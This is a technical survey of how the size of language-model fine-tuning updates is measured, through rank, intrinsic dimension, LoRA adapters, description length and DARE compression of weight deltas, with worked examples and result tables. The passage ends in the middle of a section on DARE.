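# How much information fine-tuning adds to a language model: intrinsic dimension, low rank and compressed size of weight updates

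## What a fine-tuning update is and how its size is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions, writes code or keeps to a certain tone. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. How much they have to change matters for storage and transmission, and also for safety, because the less information a new behavior needs, the easier it is to add a bad one. Researchers have been measuring this since 2018, and their results range from billions of bits to a few bytes. The results differ partly because the amount really does vary and partly because researchers measure different things under similar names.

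### Weights, training and the update

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of its weights are in tables called weight matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another by multiplication, and a mid-sized model has a few hundred of them. The 7-billion-weight OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have 32 layers and use lists of 4,096 numbers internally, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). A matrix that maps one such list to another therefore has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

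A language model first gets its weights from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts them after each batch of text to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Post-training follows and uses far less data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists its usual stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

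Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. The model gets a question and a written answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. If the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) splits RLVR into two workloads, a generator that produces answers and a trainer that adjusts the weights. GRPO, a common algorithm for the trainer, takes several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average, so a problem contributes nothing to the update if its answers are all right or all wrong.

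Whichever method a developer uses, the result is a second set of weights of the same shape as the first, and one can subtract:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines the weight update, or delta, as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. If a weight went from 0.250 to 0.253, its entry in the update is 0.003. Adding the update to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model, so the update contains the whole change that training made to the weights. Full fine-tuning can change any weight, so its update has as many entries as the model has weights.

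Rounding can distort the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits, so a change smaller than half the last bit is lost. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a first round of experiments in this format, in which 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. The measured update was an artefact of rounding, so Altaf repeated the runs at 32 bits.

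### Rank and singular values

Some matrices contain far fewer independent numbers than entries. Lecture notes by Roughgarden and Valiant (2017), *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Low-Rank Matrix Approximations*, start from a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. A smaller one of the same kind:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5&1\\6&15&3\\4&10&2\\8&20&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of (2, 5, 1). Multiplying the column of multipliers (1, 3, 2, 4) by that row gives all 12 entries, so 7 numbers are enough to describe the matrix. Such a matrix has rank 1. In general, the rank is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to the matrix. A matrix with *m* rows, *n* columns and rank *k* can be written with *k*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*.

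The singular value decomposition finds such a sum for any matrix and sorts its terms by strength. A case small enough to check by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = 4\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix on the right has rank 1 and the same overall length, so the multipliers 4 and 2, called the singular values, give the strength of each term. Dropping the weaker term leaves a matrix with 2 in every place, which is the closest rank-1 matrix to the original by summed squared error. Altaf calls the sum of the squared singular values the energy of the matrix. Here it is 16 + 4 = 20, and the stronger term accounts for 80% of it.

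The rank of this matrix is 2, and it would still be 2 if the second singular value were 0.0001. Strict rank is therefore nearly useless for describing updates from full fine-tuning, which almost always have full rank. Researchers instead use measures that account for the sizes of the singular values, but these measures give different results. For this matrix, two directions are needed to reach 90% of the energy, while the stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, is 20/16, or 1.25.

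On real updates, these measures disagree widely. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-weight model, on 10,000 instruction examples and counted the singular values above 1% of the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum, but pure noise, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, scored 99.6%, so this measure barely separated the update from noise. The update's stable rank, however, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. Such an update is both high-rank and concentrated, because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that still holds most of the energy.

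Concentration does not measure content, either. The most concentrated updates in Altaf's experiments came from training on Wikipedia text with its word order scrambled. One published pair of checkpoints, supposedly a base model and its fine-tuned version, turned out to be unrelated networks, yet their difference had almost the same stable rank as a genuine update.

### Dimensions, rank, file size and absorbed bits

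The oldest way to measure the size of an update is to count its trainable parameters. Work on intrinsic dimension trains a small number of parameters and uses a random projection to map them to a change in all the weights. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the weight matrix *W* and train two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model runs with *W* + γ*BA*, where γ is a fixed scale. Counting parameters ignores precision, so a parameter that needs 32 bits of precision counts the same as one that needs only a sign.

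Rank doesn't measure precision either, or the size and number of the matrices. Even at rank 1, the adapters that Thinking Machines put on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, have about 3 million trainable numbers in total.

Compressed file size is a closer measure of information. One first quantises the numbers, which means rounding each to a short list of permitted values, and then runs a lossless compressor over the result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) defines description length as the length of the compressed bit string. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) also count the metadata needed to decode the file. They then write the file to disk, load it back and test the model. The test is necessary because compressed adapters with similar weight errors can perform very differently.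 When they compressed the same adapter in two ways, both at about one bit per number, one version had a relative weight error of 0.54 and kept 3% of the gain from fine-tuning, while the other had an error of 0.56 and kept 86%. A size in bits therefore means little unless one also states which behavior has to survive compression, and how much of it.

The remaining measure starts from the training data and uses codelength, the number of bits needed to encode an outcome. A model that gives an outcome probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a predicted probability of one in eight takes 3 bits, and one with a probability close to 1 takes almost none. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this same quantity as its loss, so training a model to predict answers is the same as training it to compress them.

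Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a protocol between two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of the base model and have agreed on a training algorithm. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer with the current model and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both train on it, so their models stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining answer. At the end Bob has the fine-tuned model without having received any weights. The older two-part form of description length adds the bits needed to encode the model to the bits needed to encode the data given the model, but this protocol doesn't require the first term.

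Some of what Alice sent is detail that will never help again. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would still need for the same number of fresh answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer *i* when it is sent, and *L*_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode a new answer. Suppose sending a thousand answers takes 3,000 bits, and the finished model needs 2 bits for each new one. Training has then absorbed 3,000 − 1,000 × 2 = 1,000 bits of information that helps predict new answers. With random labels the expected result is zero, however thoroughly the model has memorized them, so the measure excludes pure memorization. It also depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can give a different result for the same data.

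The amount of information that training can supply is easier to estimate for reinforcement learning, because each score carries so little. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each. If a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, the whole run could supply no more than 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, which take up 48 million bits at 16 bits each.

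### One matrix in several sizes

Bits are the common currency here, and converting a single matrix into them corrects a natural misreading. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 update.

| How one writes the update | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry at 16 bits | 16,777,216 | 268,435,456 |
| One bit per entry | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Rank 16 at 16 bits | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
| Rank 1 at 16 bits | 8,192 | 131,072 |

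The second row is the format of sign compression, which records whether each weight went up or down and adds one scale per matrix (a few bits, which the table leaves out). When people describe such an update as "worth one bit", they mean one bit per weight. The sign update is 128 times the size of a rank-1 update at 16-bit precision, and the same size as a rank-128 one. For a model with 7 billion weights, one bit per weight comes to 875 megabytes.

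One bit per weight is usually more than the amount of information that fine-tuning adds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the size of the training data. The smallest model in the paper has 3 billion weights, so one bit per weight is 3 billion bits, while the largest training set takes up about 30 million bits. Anyone with the original model could reproduce the update from the training set and instructions for the training run, which together take up about a hundredth as many bits.

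### What the receiver already holds

All these sizes assume that the receiver already has the base model. David and colleagues treat the frozen model as side information available to both sender and receiver. Without it, a 40-kilobyte update would be useless, and the receiver would need the entire fine-tuned model. The size of an update therefore depends on both the new behavior and the base model, and the same behavior may require a larger update on a weaker base.

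The receiver also needs a decoder, the program that turns the message back into a working model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python with its public libraries as a fixed decoder. They count the length of the script, including any weights or data inside it, but not the libraries. They define the complexity of a task, given the base model, as the length of the shortest script that reaches a chosen score on the task.

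The sender and receiver must agree on the decoder before either sees the update. Otherwise the sender could build the update into the decoder and transmit a single bit meaning "apply it". It is easy to do a milder version of this by accident. In the reinforcement-learning estimate above, a receiver with the same problems, code and random seeds could regenerate every sampled answer and would need only the 320,000 scores. If the receiver also had the answer key, it could compute the scores and reproduce the same trained model without being sent anything.

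Replacing one general-purpose programming language with another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. That constant is negligible compared with 268 million bits, but it can exceed the size of an update of only a few bytes, and the choice of decoder then deserves as much attention as the update. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a short description may still take a lot of work to find.

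### Why compression bounds the size only from above

If a file of 2 million bits is enough to rebuild an update and keep the behavior, the shortest such file has at most 2 million bits and might have only 2,000. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues present the program lengths they report as upper bounds.

A failed attempt to compress an update does not supply the missing lower bound. If cutting the update down to rank 16 ruins the model, a different code may still succeed at a smaller size. For example, Altaf's noise matrices have full rank, and no measure of rank reveals any structure in them, but if a standard pseudo-random generator produced them, every entry can be rebuilt from a seed of a few dozen bits. Most long bit strings have no short description, because there are too few short programs to describe them all, but for any fixed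 set of axioms there is a length beyond which no proof can establish this for a particular string.

Showing that an update contains at least a given number of bits requires recovering that many bits from it. Capacity experiments do this with random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trains adapters on random sequences of 704 bits each. The base model cannot have known these sequences, so if the adapted model encodes them in fewer bits, the reduction must come from the adapter. That reduction is a lower bound on how much an adapter can hold. There is no comparable test for the number of bits a skill or habit needs, because nobody knows beforehand how much of it the base model lacked.

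## 2018 to 2021: fine-tuning in random subspaces and with low-rank adapters

In the earliest measurements, researchers restricted training in advance and looked for the point at which the restriction began to hurt performance, rather than examining finished updates. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduce intrinsic dimension with a puzzle. The solver must choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. This sets only ten conditions, so one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension of the puzzle is the remaining 10.

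### Training in a random slice

For a neural network nobody can work out this number by algebra, so Li and colleagues measured it. They froze the network's *D* starting weights, θ₀, and trained a much shorter list *z* of *d* numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The matrix *P* is random, has *D* rows and *d* columns, and stays fixed during training. Each trainable number moves all the weights, in proportions set by one column of *P*. Because *z* starts at zero, the network starts at its usual initial weights. Training searches a random *d*-dimensional slice through the space of possible weights. If the good solutions form a flat set with *s* dimensions, a random slice almost surely misses it when *d* is below *D* − *s* and almost surely meets it otherwise. Real solution sets are curved, and this threshold isn't guaranteed for them, so the experimenters raised *d* and retrained until they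 found a good solution.

What counts as good is a convention. When Li and colleagues asked for performance equal to that of ordinary training, the answer varied widely. It could come out nearly as large as *D* if the ordinary network was very well tuned, or drop sharply if the restriction happened to reduce overfitting. They settled on 90% of the ordinary network's accuracy, or of its reward in control tasks, and the smallest *d* that reaches this level is now usually written d90. These are some of their measurements:

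| Task and type of network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The video game Pong, convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

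On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network with 1.2 million weights did not reach the threshold even with 500,000 dimensions.

Adding weights to a network hardly changed d90. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and d90 by a factor of 1.33. The extra weights mostly added more ways of solving the problem. d90 depends on the type of network as well as on the task, and type mattered more than size. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, but the convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related, needed 1,400 instead of 290.

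The amount of information in the random labels is known, so d90 can be roughly compared with it in bits. A random choice among ten digits carries 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 training labels hold at most 166,000 bits. The 190,000 trained numbers take up 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, about 37 times as much. Li and colleagues accordingly treat *d* as an upper bound on the description length of a solution, and note that each number could also be stored at lower precision.

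### d90 for language models

The method also works for fine-tuning if training starts from a pretrained model's weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that learn by filling in masked words. The obstacle was the size of the random matrix. RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, so with *d* = 1,000 the matrix alone would take up 1.42 terabytes.

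They avoided storing it by using the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already tried on their largest networks. It replaces the random matrix with a product of simple ones:

$$M = HG\Pi HB$$

The matrices are applied from right to left. *B* randomly flips the signs of some entries, *H* mixes all the entries, Π shuffles them, *G* multiplies each by a random number, and *H* mixes them again. *H* is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 in a pattern that makes multiplication very fast. The product behaves much like a dense random matrix, but its memory use grows only in proportion to *D*.

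Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a layer-wise variant. For a model with *m* layers, they took *m* of the *d* trainable numbers and used each to scale the change in one layer:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i P(z)_i$$

*i* is the layer, λᵢ is its trained scale, and *z* has *d* − *m* entries. Training can then concentrate the change in the layers where it helps most, while the total number of trainable parameters stays the same.

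Their two main tasks ask whether two sentences mean the same. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs from general text, and QQP has 363,000 pairs of questions. The measured values of d90 were:

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-wise | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
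| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result is the 207 in the bottom row. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take 828 bytes. Anyone with RoBERTa-Large and the random seed could use them to rebuild a model that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score on the paraphrase task. QQP has about a hundred times as much training data, yet RoBERTa-Large needed less than four times as many dimensions for it. This fits the idea that d90 depends more on the rule a model has to learn than on the number of training examples.

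### How the threshold and the starting point change the result

The d90 threshold is 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which is less than 90% of the improvement over guessing. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning, which puts the threshold at 76.5%. On an evenly balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%, so a model at the threshold has made 26.5 of the 35 points of improvement, or about 76%. The behavioral rate of David and colleagues uses a share of the improvement, so 90% on their measure is a stricter requirement than d90.

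The last few points of performance can also require many more dimensions. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deeper type of convolutional network, in random subspaces on CIFAR-10. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to match the level required of the older convolutional network, and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher baseline.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, explain both this and the effect of the starting point. They trained small image classifiers in random slices many times and recorded how often training reached a given loss. The success rate jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of *d*. The position of the jump moved up when they asked for a lower loss and moved down when they first gave the network a few steps of ordinary training. Their theory puts it at approximately

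$$d^* = D - w^2$$

where *w* measures how wide the set of good weights looks from the starting point. The same set looks wider from nearby, just as a building fills more of one's view from across the street than from across town, and a random slice is then more likely to hit it. *The Goldilocks Zone* also reports that the intrinsic dimension of a network depends on its initialisation.

If a few steps of ordinary training lower the threshold, pretraining should lower it much more. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by pretraining a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measuring d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. On every task d90 fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining didn't use the task data. It was consistently higher for tasks known to be difficult, such as ANLI, which tests inference between sentences, than for judging whether a Yelp review was positive.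 They set the target score for each d90 from full fine-tuning of the same checkpoint. Later checkpoints generally scored higher, so d90 fell even though the target generally rose.

Larger models also tended to have a lower d90. This comparison covered eight published model families on MRPC, and the trend also appeared on other datasets. It is weaker evidence than the pretraining experiment, because the models differed in training data and method as well as in size. The researchers lacked the resources to pretrain many models from scratch for a controlled comparison. Among models of similar size, the pretraining method made a large difference to d90.

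Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as learning a compression scheme for language tasks, so that a better base model needs a shorter message for each new one. They connect this to generalisation through a bound on the test error:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of training examples. The reasoning is that a few hundred numbers of limited precision can describe only so many models, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large training set by luck. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, the square root is about 0.24. With all 355 million weights in place of *d*, it would be about 310, which is useless as a bound on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The O hides a constant, so 0.24 indicates the bound's rough scale and is not a guaranteed error rate.

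The bound applies only to models trained inside the random subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space. Their experiments show that a small update exists and that restricted training can find it. The experiments covered only classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few labels and may need little more than a better way to read out what it already represents.

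### Low-rank adapters

These results inspired the practical method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. They hypothesised that the update to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". This doesn't follow from a small d90, because an update built from 200 random patterns normally has full rank in every matrix. Conversely, a rank-1 update to every matrix of a large model can contain millions of trained numbers. LoRA also learns the directions of the update, whereas the earlier method drew them at random.

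In LoRA, Hu and colleagues add the product *BA* to the frozen matrix *W*, scaled by a fixed factor α/*r*, where α is a constant and *r* is the rank. If *W* turns lists of *d*_in numbers into lists of *d*_out numbers, *B* and *A* together contain *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) numbers. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each matrix is multiplied by the other.

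The reduction was large for GPT-3, the largest model in the experiments, with 175 billion weights. Each of its attention matrices, which control how information passes between tokens, has 12,288 rows and columns, or 151 million entries. A rank-1 update to one of them has 24,576 trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two kinds of attention matrix, query and value, in each of the 96 layers, for a total of 4.7 million trainable numbers at rank 1. At rank 4, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. After training, one can add *BA* to *W*, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

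They tested the effect of rank on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and on MultiNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task and adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL, query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
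| WikiSQL, all four kinds | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI, query | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI, query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI, all four kinds | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8 on WikiSQL and 89.5 on MultiNLI. Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI, so a rank-1 adapter on two kinds of matrix did about as well as changing all 175 billion weights. Fine-tuning also changed the model's behavior substantially, since GPT-3 got only 40.6% on MultiNLI with six worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

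Adapter placement mattered more than rank. With the same number of trainable parameters, rank-8 adapters on the query matrices alone scored 70.4 on WikiSQL, while rank-4 adapters on both the query and value matrices scored 73.7.

A flat row in this table can mean that adding rank is a poor way to learn more about the task, rather than that there is nothing more to learn. Hu and colleagues also combined rank-64 adapters with a dozen trained input vectors, which act like extra words in the prompt. Accuracy on WikiSQL rose from 73.6 to 76.2, although the vectors added less than 0.1% to the number of trained parameters.

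Rank made more difference on the much smaller GPT-2 Medium. On a task that turns tables of restaurant data into sentences, the validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16, and fell no further at higher ranks. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, peaked at rank 4, but Hu and colleagues had tuned some of the training settings at that rank.

The LoRA researchers did not expect a low rank to work everywhere. For example, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining. Their GPT-3 tests involved producing labels, database queries and short summaries of chats, which are narrow tasks compared with the general assistant training that became common later. Researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on more demanding training data in 2024 and 2025. Later reinforcement-learning experiments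 used updates even smaller than rank 1, down to a few bytes.

### Which directions the update strengthens

Hu and colleagues investigated why such a low rank was enough by training the same GPT-3 model with adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 and comparing the directions the two had learned. On a similarity scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the adapters' strongest directions scored above 0.5, and the remaining directions scored much lower. Two rank-64 runs with different random seeds also had some directions in common, while two random matrices had none. Hu and colleagues concluded that the strongest directions provide most of the benefit and that many of the others may be noise from training.

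They then compared these directions with the base model's query matrix in layer 48. The matrix has a size of 61.95, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its part along the four directions of a rank-4 update has a size of only 0.32, compared with 0.02 along four random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest directions. The base matrix is therefore much larger along the update's directions than along random ones, but still very small compared with its strongest directions. The update itself has a size of 6.91, about 21 times the base matrix's 0.32 along the same directions.

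This evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but hardly used. That would explain why a small update can have a large effect, since it only has to select and strengthen features already in the base model. At rank 64 the amplification was only about twofold, which is consistent with many of the extra directions contributing little. However, the analysis is correlational, and the published amplification figures come from a single layer. Hu and colleagues say only that the update potentially amplifies such features, and they leave open how fine-tuning transforms what a model has learned.

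### Why low rank can be enough near the pretrained weights

Most theoretical explanations start from the assumption that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. One can then approximate the model's output by a straight line through the pretrained weights:

$$f(W+\delta) \approx f(W) + \langle \nabla f(W), \delta\rangle$$

The gradient ∇*f*(*W*) measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The angle brackets denote the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of the update δ. If the approximation holds throughout training, each input's gradient stays fixed, and what the model learns depends only on how similar these gradients are to one another.

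*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain training in random subspaces. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into far fewer dimensions approximately preserves the similarities within a set of vectors. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of vectors and the acceptable error, but not on how many entries each vector has. Training in a random subspace therefore follows nearly the same course as full fine-tuning, even in a model with hundreds of millions of weights. The same argument applies to LoRA if one of its two matrices stays close to its random starting values.

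For LoRA this explanation asks for too much. The required rank grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so an error of 10% calls for a rank on the order of 100. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, trace the problem to the assumption that the random matrix hardly learns. They keep the linear approximation but let both matrices train. (NTK, for neural tangent kernel, is the usual name for the similarity between gradients.)

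Their main argument is a matter of counting. With *N* training examples and *K* outputs per example, the update affects the training predictions through only *KN* weighted sums of its entries. Two updates with the same sums give the same predictions. As long as the rank is high enough, one can change the update without changing any of the sums, and a suitable change lowers the rank. One can repeat this until

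$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN$$

A small example from the paper shows how the number of examples matters. Suppose that two training examples require a 2 by 2 update to have −4 in its lower right corner and off-diagonal entries that cancel. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-2&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

meets both conditions, and its second row is −2 times its first, so it has rank 1. Now suppose there are three examples, which require 1 in the upper left corner, 4 in the lower right and again off-diagonal entries that cancel. No rank-1 matrix can do this, because the product of the off-diagonal entries would have to be 4, and two numbers that cancel never have a positive product. The solution needs rank 2.

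With 32 examples and two labels, *KN* is 64 and there is always a solution of rank 10 or less. Jang and colleagues prove that at rank 11 or higher, gradient descent will almost surely not get stuck in a solution worse than the best one if a tiny random term is added to the loss. When they tested this on a linearised version of RoBERTa-Base, adapters of different ranks all reached the same training loss, but those of lower rank took longer. A very low rank may therefore slow training without worsening the final result.

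The guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows. MultiNLI has about 392,000 training examples and three labels, so the formula guarantees only a solution of rank about 1,500, but Hu and colleagues got good results with rank 1. Real tasks must have far more structure than a count of examples can capture, and the theory doesn't describe that structure.

Ordinary training may not reach a low-rank solution even when one exists. Nothing in full fine-tuning forces the rank of the update down, and the real updates that Altaf discusses have full rank in the strict sense. LoRA limits the rank directly, and its adapters are also affected by weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Jang and colleagues show that penalising the squared entries of *A* and *B* amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours updates with few strong directions.

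Malladi and colleagues tested how well the linear approximation describes real fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label. One criterion was that the approximation recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold they chose by hand. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all the criteria. A good prompt, such as adding "It was" to a film review and letting the model fill in "great" or "terrible", was essential because it makes the task resemble pretraining. When the task was to sort questions by type and the prompt was just a colon, fine-tuning with 16 examples per label reached 80.3% accuracy, while a method that used only the pretrained model's gradients reached 56.0%.

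MultiNLI was among the tasks that failed, which is awkward for the theory because a rank-1 adapter worked on it for GPT-3. The two experiments used very different models and amounts of data, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but LoRA clearly works in cases where no one has confirmed the linear picture.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to justify this assumption by arguing that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime when a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) proves that low-rank solutions exist without linearising the network around those values, but it assumes a penalty on the sum of the singular values. Neither result explains fine-tuning without an added penalty.

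Some researchers think low-rank fine-tuning still lacks a satisfactory theory. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) argues that writing the update as a product of two matrices can turn a smooth optimisation problem into a non-smooth one, to which standard guarantees don't apply. It also criticises an analysis of COLA, a relative of LoRA, for studying full-rank updates instead of the low-rank ones it should explain. It constructs a case with 3 by 3 matrices in which low-rank training diverges, and warns that the good results so far may not carry over to other models and data.

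## 2023 to 2025: compressing finished updates by dropping entries and keeping signs

LoRA restricts the update before training starts. From 2023, other researchers instead compressed the update after training. They subtracted the base model from fully fine-tuned models and looked for the smallest file that would restore the fine-tuned behavior. Their aim was usually practical, because a company that serves many versions of one base model can then keep a single copy of the base in memory and load a small file for each version. Aghajanyan and colleagues had acknowledged that their small updates came from restricted training, which gave little evidence about the updates that ordinary fine-tuning produces. The later compression results also help address that gap.

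### Dropping entries at random

The simplest of these methods is DARE, short for "drop and rescale". Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, apply it in three steps, without any data or further training:

1. Set each entry of the update to zero with probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Divide every surviving entry by 1 − *p*.
3. Add the result to the base model.

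At *p* = 0.9, about nine entries in ten vanish and the rest grow tenfold. To see how a model could survive this, consider one output of a weight matrix. The output is a sum over the inputs, and entry *j* of the update contributes an amount *c*ⱼ, its own value times input *j*. After DARE this contribution ĉⱼ is *c*ⱼ/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise zero. Its average is the same as before, but it now varies:

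$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c_j] = (1-p)\cdot\frac{c_j}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = c_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat c_j) = \frac{c_j^2}{1-p} - c_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,c_j^2$$

The variances add, so the typical size of the output noise is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times the square root of the sum of the *c*ⱼ².

If 4,096 entries each contribute 0.001 with the same sign, their total is 4.1. The noise is 0.19 at *p* = 0.9, less than 5% of the total, and 0.64 at *p* = 0.99. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about 0.064. The noise stays the same, so it is three times the total at *p* = 0.9 and ten times at *p* = 0.99. DARE can therefore work only if most of the contributions that matter share a sign.

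Yu and colleagues tested models from several families, fine-tuned for chat, mathematics, code and sentence classification. They could drop 90% of the entries in the weight updates and rescale the rest without much loss. In WizardMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the full fine-tuned model. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68.

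Larger models tolerate more. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still performed well, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeltaDQ*, also ran DARE on two of these models and measured accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Entries kept | WizardMath-7B | WizardMath-70B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.5 | 81.8 |
| 1 in 16 | 48.6 | 81.1 |
| 1 in 32 | 46.1 | – |
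| 1 in 64 | 29.9 | – |
| 1 in 128 | 1.8 | 79.1 |
| 1 in 256 | – | 71.7 |
| 1 in 512 | – | 37.5 |

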